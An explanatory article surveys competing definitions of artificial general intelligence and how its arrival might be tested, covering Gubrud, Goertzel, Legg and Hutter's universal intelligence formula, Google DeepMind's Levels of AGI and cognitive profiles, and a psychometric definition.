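# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and how its arrival would be recognised

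## What artificial general intelligence means and why its definitions differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is general in its abilities and, on most definitions, at least about as capable as people. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about how many tasks such a system has to master, which people it has to match, and whether it also has to be cheap, independent or able to learn. The disagreement matters because several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal and some people now say that it exists. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said so after the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026)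 that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Both statements can be correct because they use the term for different things.

### Where the term came from

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, had in mind machines that think, learn and reason as people do, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). This proved far harder than he expected, and over the following decades most researchers turned to one kind of problem at a time, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. This work became known as narrow AI.

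The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which considered how self-replicating factories and advanced AI might upset the balance between military powers. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase" of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a machine did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious, as long as it could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle.

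Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and a group of AI researchers invented it again about five years later, learning of his paper only some years afterwards. Ben Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its way, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) wrote for the volume, gives an intermediate title, "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel credits the phrase to Legg alone, while *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Goertzel, Legg and the AI developer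 Peter Voss together.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024) that the term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks, such as chess with the computer Deep Blue, and who wanted to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as pejorative because it implied that everyone else's work was trivial.

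In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) conceded that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term" and offered a loose definition. AGI systems have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can deal with "a variety of complex problems" in many different settings, and can learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were built. The definition mentions neither work nor human-level ability. The editors argued against the rival label "human-level intelligence" because people are good at some things and poor at others, which makes it hard to say what their level would be for a machine built very differently. Much of the later disagreement follows from the difference between this definition, which is based on versatility, and Gubrud's, which is based on the jobs a machine could take over.

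### The choices inside a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that observing better AI systems will settle what AGI means. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. The paper likens general intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Such a term expresses praise and has many parts to its meaning, and rival groups each apply it in their own favour while knowing that others apply it differently. One can still list the points on which the definitions differ.

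One difference between definitions is how many tasks a system must be able to do. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the common definition as a system that would match or exceed people across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter uses "most", and Gubrud used "essentially any". If a system can do 600 tasks on a list of 1,000, it passes under "most" and fails under the other two. The result also depends on who wrote the list, because there is no natural unit for counting tasks, so "keeping a company's books" can be one entry or fifty.

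Definitions also differ in whether they include physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Few current definitions include such tasks. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that people dropped the physical world from the definition because machines kept struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This lowered the standard where machines were weakest. The restriction may still be sensible, but it excludes a great deal of human work that involves using the hands.

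A definition can measure a system against the median adult, a skilled professional or the best expert in the world. The choice matters a great deal for specialised work. Most adults cannot draft a merger agreement, so a system could do better than the median adult and still be useless to a law firm. METR sets its bar at expert level and includes complex projects that last for months. Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point on a scale that continues well beyond it.

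Some definitions of artificial general intelligence are based on what a system can do, and others on its effects once people use it. METR mentions two thresholds based on effects, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in the world economy. A system can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. A very capable system would have no effect on the economy if its developer withheld it or a regulator banned its use, and a narrow product could earn $100 billion if it sold well enough.

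Definitions also differ in whether they emphasise present skill or the capacity to learn. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) contrasts definitions based on human-level performance over a broad range of tasks with definitions based on adaptation, such as that of the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as "adaptation with limited resources". The paper's own standard is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can decide what is worth finding out and then plan and carry out useful experiments. How a system acquired its skills is irrelevant under a performance definition but matters most under an adaptation definition, so a system that started with every skill but could not learn a new one would fail the adaptation definition.

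Wang's phrase "limited resources" also makes efficiency relevant. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Not everyone would count inefficiency against a system. Peter Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* treats a loss of efficiency as a consequence of flexibility, which would mean that a general system normally needs more resources for any one task than a program built for that task alone.

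Some definitions explicitly require autonomy, while others don't mention it. Goertzel and Pennachin required self-control, and OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous" systems. The Argentine news site Infobae, in *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), distinguishes AI that writes, programs and operates a computer under human supervision from AI that could be left to work alone, as a trusted employee could. The article suggests that people who say AI has already reached human level nearly always mean the supervised kind.

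### Generality and level of performance

Two of these choices, the range of tasks and the level of skill, are separate but easily confused. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, which it does faster and more accurately than any person, but it can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general because a user could ask them for almost anything and get some kind of attempt. They were also bad at most tasks and, as Musser puts it, barely articulate.

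Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers breadth enough for AGI. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. Someone who also requires professional skill could agree about what the models can do and still conclude that they are not AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, that is, AI well above the human level, and so confuse breadth with level of ability. Goertzel has proposed a formal distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its degree. He also warns against taking "general" literally, since every real system, people included, will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

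### From a definition to a test

AGI researchers sometimes face the question "How will you know when you've done it?", and Brandon Rohrer admitted in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that collectively they could not yet answer it. The missing step is operationalisation, which means turning a definition into a test with a stated procedure and pass mark. To operationalise "can do a lawyer's work", for example, an examiner might choose 200 old case files, have the system draft a legal opinion on each, mix these with opinions by practising lawyers, and ask senior lawyers to grade them all without knowing who wrote which. The system passes if its average grade is at least that of the median lawyer. Every part of this test is open to challenge, including the choice of drafting over negotiation and the use of the median, and a second examiner with the same definition could build a test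 that gives a different result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Exams written for humans, such as the American bar exam for lawyers, have often served as benchmarks. They are convenient because the questions, marking scheme and human scores already exist.

A benchmark always tests a model inside a harness, the software that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees during the test. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, has used both a standard harness that does not depend on the developer and an adapter that preserves the reasoning of OpenAI's model between requests. Using the adapter is like letting a candidate keep notes during an exam. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so comparing models tested in different harnesses can be misleading.

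Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. The bar exam has a fair amount of construct validity for people, because a person who passes can usually also read a contract and follow an argument. The inference is weaker for a machine. Mitchell objects that such exams do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that has learned flexibly, so a machine with the same score as a person may not have the same abilities. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, discuss this problem as external validity and cite the debate over whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure understanding at all.

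The inference is weak partly because of jagged capability, where a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that seem no harder. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that Google DeepMind describes current models as ahead of most people in mathematics and factual recall, but behind them in learning from new experience and reading social situations. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, for reasons psychologists dispute, so an examiner can test a few of a person's abilities and guess at the rest. That guess is unsafe for a jagged system, and an average score can hide important gaps.

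### Task generality and the obsolescence criterion

Task generality is the range of different tasks and settings in which a system performs well. The idea comes from Goertzel and Pennachin's "variety of complex problems", and most AGI benchmarks are designed to measure some form of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data that a system can take in, and success on tasks or data absent from its training. A system can score high on one of these and low on another. There is also no agreed catalogue of tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so any measure of task generality depends on which tasks its designers chose and how they weighted them.

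Under the obsolescence criterion, AI counts as AGI once it makes people unnecessary in most practical work. Gubrud's concern with replacing human brains came close to this in 1997, and the best-known similar definition is in OpenAI's charter. The evidence comes from the workplace. If a firm still has to employ someone to check the output, correct it and take over when the system gets stuck, that person is still necessary, however broad the system's abilities. The early language models could do a considerable range of tasks but made almost nobody unnecessary. Conversely, ten thousand narrow programs, each built for one job and unable to do anything else, could conceivably take over most practical work between them, which would meet the criterion without any of them being general.

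## Breadth of tasks: Legg and Hutter's measure and Google DeepMind's levels

Measuring how general a system is requires a collection of tasks to test it on, and people disagree about which tasks to include. Shane Legg, who suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", helped develop two very different answers. In 2007, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter included every environment that a computer could simulate, which led to an exact formula that nobody can calculate. In 2023, he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind restricted the collection to cognitive tasks that people do, and graded machines by comparing them with people.

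### Intelligence as success across environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they condensed from informal ones by psychologists and other experts. They wanted a measure that could cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. An IQ score would not work because it only places a person relative to a group of other people, and a machine might fall far outside that group.

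The agent being tested may not understand instructions, so Legg and Hutter use rewards to set its goal, a method borrowed from animal training. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. A cleverer agent also keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns the reward differs between environments, so the same set-up can represent a chess match, a puzzle or an exam.

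The measure includes every environment whose rules a computer could run, chance events included, provided that the total reward can never exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all environments, and the result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with K = 11 has a weight of 1/2,048.

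The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong. Legg and Hutter conclude that people already treat the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence, and they chose the weights so that an agent that uses it will do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the answer examiners expect in a number puzzle does not show that simple patterns are the right ones to favour everywhere.

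The formula does rank some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, earns a lot of reward in the chess environment and very little elsewhere. Chess is also fairly complex, so the formula gives it little weight, and Deep Blue's total score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records the action it took after each observation and the reward that followed, then usually repeats the action that has earned the most reward. That program would be hopeless at chess but could exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments, so it scores higher than Deep Blue.

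### The choice of reference machine

A program has to run on some computer, and the length of the shortest program depends on which one. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. Choosing it is rather like choosing a programming language. Chess needs a very short program in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chess board, but it might need several pages in another.

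An example with three environments shows why this matters. Agent A, a specialist, earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0.2 in each of the others. Agent B earns 0.6 in all three. On one reference machine, the environments have K values of 1, 2 and 3, and on another the order is reversed.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
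| Reward of agent A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Reward of agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | |
| Weights on the first machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| Weights on the second machine | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.275 | 0.525 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575, so it counts as more intelligent than B. On the second, A scores 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.275, well below B, although both agents behave exactly as before. B's score is the same on both machines only because its rewards are equal in all three environments.

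Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine but thought the dependence was slight. A translation program lets one machine imitate another, so switching machines can lengthen the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. Two extra bits hardly affect the measured complexity of a million-bit program. But K is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so two extra bits divide an environment's weight by four, as happens to the first environment in the example.

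Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They also show how to favour any behaviour that a computer can carry out, using an environment that acts normally while the agent keeps to that behaviour and gives no reward forever once it departs from it. On a machine that makes this environment simple enough, the favoured agent scores close to the maximum, even if it does nothing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score in Legg and Hutter's original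 paper, can score close to the minimum. Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, concludes with Leike that the score is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say they should count as unnatural. The obvious fix is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. An agent that learns will probably still beat one that acts at random on any ordinary machine. The choice of machine is a problem for closer comparisons, like the one between A and B, and a dispute about whether a system has reached AGI is likely to be close.

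The weighting also makes the measure less broad than it looks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. Most tasks that interest an employer would presumably take programs far longer than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could improve enormously at them with almost no change in its score.

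### A definition that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed reference machine, no one could work out the score, because no general method can compute K. Suppose a programmer finds a 500-bit program that describes an environment. To prove that 500 is the minimum, she has to rule out every shorter program. Some of these will still be running after a year and might still produce the right description. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. So she knows that K is at most 500, but she may never learn its exact value.

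Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that longer calculations can approximate its true value more closely but never compute it exactly. They note that this makes a practical test hard to build. A real test could also run the agent in only a finite sample of environments, and the examiner would have to decide how to choose them.

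Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it contains no pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many and accept that they might miss one. If they defined "random" as "passes our present tests", someone could construct a patterned sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a good defence of the formula as theory, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular system qualifies.

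Kei-Sing Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that Legg and Hutter's definition fits poorly where there is no clear environment, goal or reward, as with programs that generate images or videos. One can make such a program fit by treating the user's request as the observation, the output as the action and the user's rating as the reward. But the measured intelligence then depends mostly on the rating, and the formula doesn't specify whose rating to use.

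The measure is also of limited use for recognising AGI because it ranks agents without a pass mark or a human comparator, so there is no score at which a system becomes "as intelligent as a person". Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but they noted that much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from the human senses, and they left open whether a person would beat some existing learning algorithms. If not, the measure would rank those algorithms above humans even though they could not do a person's job.

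### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine earlier definitions and tests and drew six principles from them. They did not try to cover every environment, as Legg and Hutter had.

One principle is to judge a system's capabilities, not the processes behind them. The system need not think as people do or have conscious experience, which nobody knows how to test. Another is to require both generality and performance. Morris and colleagues agree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that language models are general, but argue that a model that is unreliable at writing code and doing mathematics does not yet perform well enough. They do not require physical tasks, though the ability to do them would add to a system's generality. They do require what they call metacognitive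 abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.

The fourth principle is to judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it has been deployed. The fifth is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score automatically. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI. This principle follows the example of the levels for self-driving cars, which let regulators and manufacturers discuss a partly automated car without arguing about whether it is "really" driverless.

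The result is a grid with rows for performance levels and two columns for breadth. In the abridged version below, the examples for the top two levels come from the copy of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing online piecework |
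| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, image generators | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
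| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

In 2023, Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots in the "Emerging AGI" cell. They thought these models had reached the Competent level at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but were still at the Emerging level at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. To move up, a model needed to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

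Morris and colleagues use the grid to compare rival definitions on one scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived amounts to saying that systems had reached "Emerging AGI", which Morris and colleagues accept. They match "Virtuoso AGI" with OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. They consider "Competent AGI" the best fit for many of the other definitions. People who disagree about whether a system is AGI can use the grid to find out whether they disagree about the system or only about which cell should be called AGI.

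A rating needs to give both the performance level and whether it is for narrow or general AI. AI Business, in *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), reported that Legg placed current models at level 3 (Expert) but said they remained narrow. Someone who remembered only "level 3 of AGI" would think the models were two levels above where Morris and colleagues had put them in the general column.

### What the percentiles leave open

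The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids the weakness of using the median adult as the comparator for specialised work, but it sets a bar that no single person could clear if the list includes enough such work. The median radiologist can't prepare a tax return as well as the median tax accountant, or translate Finnish as well as the median Finnish translator. The range of sk ills that "Competent AGI" describes is therefore closer to that of a whole workforce than to that of one competent person.

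The word "most" also allows a system to earn a high rating despite serious weaknesses. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and one system reaches the 95th percentile on 60 of them and the 5th percentile on the other 40. If "most" means more than half, it counts as Expert AGI. A second system that reaches the 49th percentile on all 100 does not count as Competent, yet many employers would prefer it because it has no serious weakness. Morris and colleagues partly address this by recommending that developers publish the mixture of levels behind a model's overall rating, but the rating alone does not show how uneven the model's performance is.

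Google DeepMind's grid treats breadth much more coarsely than skill, with only two columns, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* proposes five levels of generality instead. A system that could do all of a firm's legal and accounting work, and nothing else, would be hard to place in either column.

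Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of test tasks, which they did not supply. They illustrate part of the difficulty with five challenges from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system that fails some of these may not be AGI, but one that passes all five might still fail at another task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the framework for making generality explicit but says it has not been fully operationalised. It adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. That tie is a practical concern because Google DeepMind would be grading systems it builds itself.

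The choice of tasks also involves a judgement about what is worth doing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the framework among accounts of AGI that begin with seemingly neutral aims, such as a common language for comparing models. Ecological validity requires tasks that people value, and people value different things. An examiner who devotes half the list to software tasks and includes only one task about looking after a frightened child has made a value judgement, and scoring the results by percentile does not remove it.

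### Judging what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it

Morris and colleagues separate a system's potential from its deployment because laws and public opinion can decide whether a system meets any definition based on effects. If AGI meant actually replacing workers, a system could become AGI on the day parliament lifted a ban on it, without any change to the system itself. A definition based on potential avoids this problem. It is also more useful for judging danger, since an unreleased system could still be capable of harm.

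Legg's remarks in 2024 suggest that the two dates might be decades apart. AI Business reported his view that AGI might appear in AI models soon but that its practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. The announcement would come at the start of those decades under the Levels of AGI and near the end under the obsolescence criterion.

However, potential is harder to observe than use. When a firm relies on a system for a year, its staff discover odd invoices and contradictory instructions that no examiner thought to include in a laboratory test. The examiner also has to define "can do". A system that completes a task once in 20 attempts, or only with $5,000 of computing per attempt, has in some sense shown the potential to do it, and the grid does not record cost. The fourth principle therefore seems right as a definition, but applying it depends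 more on tests that do not yet exist.

### Minimal AGI

Legg uses a simpler scale, which he described in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry that The Decoder covered in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025). On this scale, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

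In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg described how he would recognise AGI. He defined it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can, which is close to what he now calls minimal AGI. Examiners would assemble a wide range of tests and measure how people perform on them. If a system matched people on all of these, the examiners would try to invent new cognitive tasks on which it fell short. If they could not find any "even with effort", Legg would call the system AGI. He accepted that some undiscovered gap might remain but thought it would make no practical difference.

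This works much like the tests for randomness that he and Hutter described in 2007, where a sequence passes if nobody can find a pattern in it. It has the same weakness, because whether anyone finds a gap depends on who looks and for how long. If outsiders searched for a year, with a cash prize for every gap, and found none, that would be much stronger evidence than an afternoon's failed search by the developer's own staff.

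Minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI in that it does not require specialised skills most people lack, such as reading an X-ray, but harder in that it allows fewer failures. A system could be Competent AGI while failing at a third of all cognitive tasks, whereas in the test Legg described to Patel, failing at a single ordinary task that people can do is enough to disqualify it.

Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In 2024 he gave even odds of AGI by 2028, according to AI Business. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* (2026). He also said that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI. The same report gives Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system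 with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds more like Legg's full AGI than his minimal one, so "AGI by 2028" may mean different things even within one company.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan for the missing tests, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the open-ended list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties taken from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can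 do.

The procedure has three steps. First, examiners give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, so the answers cannot have been in its training data, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

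This differs from the Levels of AGI in two ways. Systems are compared with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, rather than with skilled adults. The profile also keeps the ten results separate, so a poor memory result remains visible even when the reasoning result is excellent.

Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark, but they do interpret some possible profiles. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it outperforms at memory need not be the half it outperforms at reasoning. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system just above the median in each would match only about one person in 1,024 in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but still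 less than half. The claim is safer for a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. At most 1% of people outperform it in each faculty, so at most 10% outperform it in any, and it matches at least 90% of the sample in all ten. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on the answers, and the team was working with academics on private replacements. They decided to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this makes the result depend partly on the harness.

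They do not think a profile could replace trials in the workplace. It omits speed, which matters a great deal in a self-driving car, and a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks. A profile might still help to explain why a system failed at a job.

### Are people general?

All of DeepMind's proposals use people as the standard of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, think this is a mistake. They argue that evolution made people good at the things that mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program on an ordinary computer can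 beat him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is less bad than the rest. Bats can find their way by echo, which people cannot do well. On this view, a definition that equates "general" with "human" is a contradiction in terms.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in December 2025, with Elon Musk's support. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people never have enough of these, and that a person with finite memory and a finite life can deal with only a tiny part of all possible problems.

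They are right about that, and the appeal to unlimited time and memory does not help Hassabis much. With unlimited memory, an old home computer can also run any program, and nobody considers it a general intelligence. His distinction between "general" and "universal" is a better argument. Legg and Hutter chose the word "universal" for performance across all computable environments, and they never claimed that people would score well. When Morris and colleagues call a system general, they mean that it covers a wide range of cognitive tasks people do. Renaming this "human-range AI" would leave every threshold in the grid unchanged, and it would be just as hard to tell whether a given system had crossed one.

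The chess example also confuses breadth with level of skill. Losing to a computer shows that Carlsen's skill is low by a machine's standards, not that his abilities are narrow. Legg and Hutter had used chess to make nearly the opposite point. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. This ability to adapt is a large part of what people mean when they call human intelligence general, and people have it even though they cannot echolocate.

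Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that the name of a field's final goal affects what researchers try to build, and that imitating people is too limited an aim when people cannot do some of the most useful tasks. This is a reasonable argument about research priorities, but it has less bearing on whether machines can now do what people do.

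Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system qualifies if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure this by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition, but reject his use of people as the benchmark. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist would.

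They also claim that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter's weights are very unequal, so an agent could concentrate on the simple environments and still score well, and their formula measures agents without requiring any of them to achieve the maximum score. Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal leaves "utility" undefined, so it is unclear which tasks outside the human range count. Speed of learning also depends on what is being learned. One system may pick up a new programming language in an hour but need a month to learn to calm an angry customer, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster, an examiner would again have to choose a collection of tasks and decide how much each one counts.

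## A score built from human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and level of skill. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory of human abilities behind the tests. The paper lists ten abilities and includes a pass mark and results. Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles, published five months later in March 2026, had no pass mark or real results.

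### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he named *g* for general intelligence, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later psychologists looked for more specific abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at mazes also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads, but are less reliably good at vocabulary, the method puts mazes and rotation under one ability and vocabulary under another.

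The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results in three levels. *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and many narrow ones, such as remembering a list of words, are at the bottom. A table by McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and the theory has more than 80 narrow ones. Most major IQ tests now follow it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes the theory as the most thoroughly researched classification of human abilities and uses it to choose tasks for AI systems. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it only summarises a person's scores and does not cause them.

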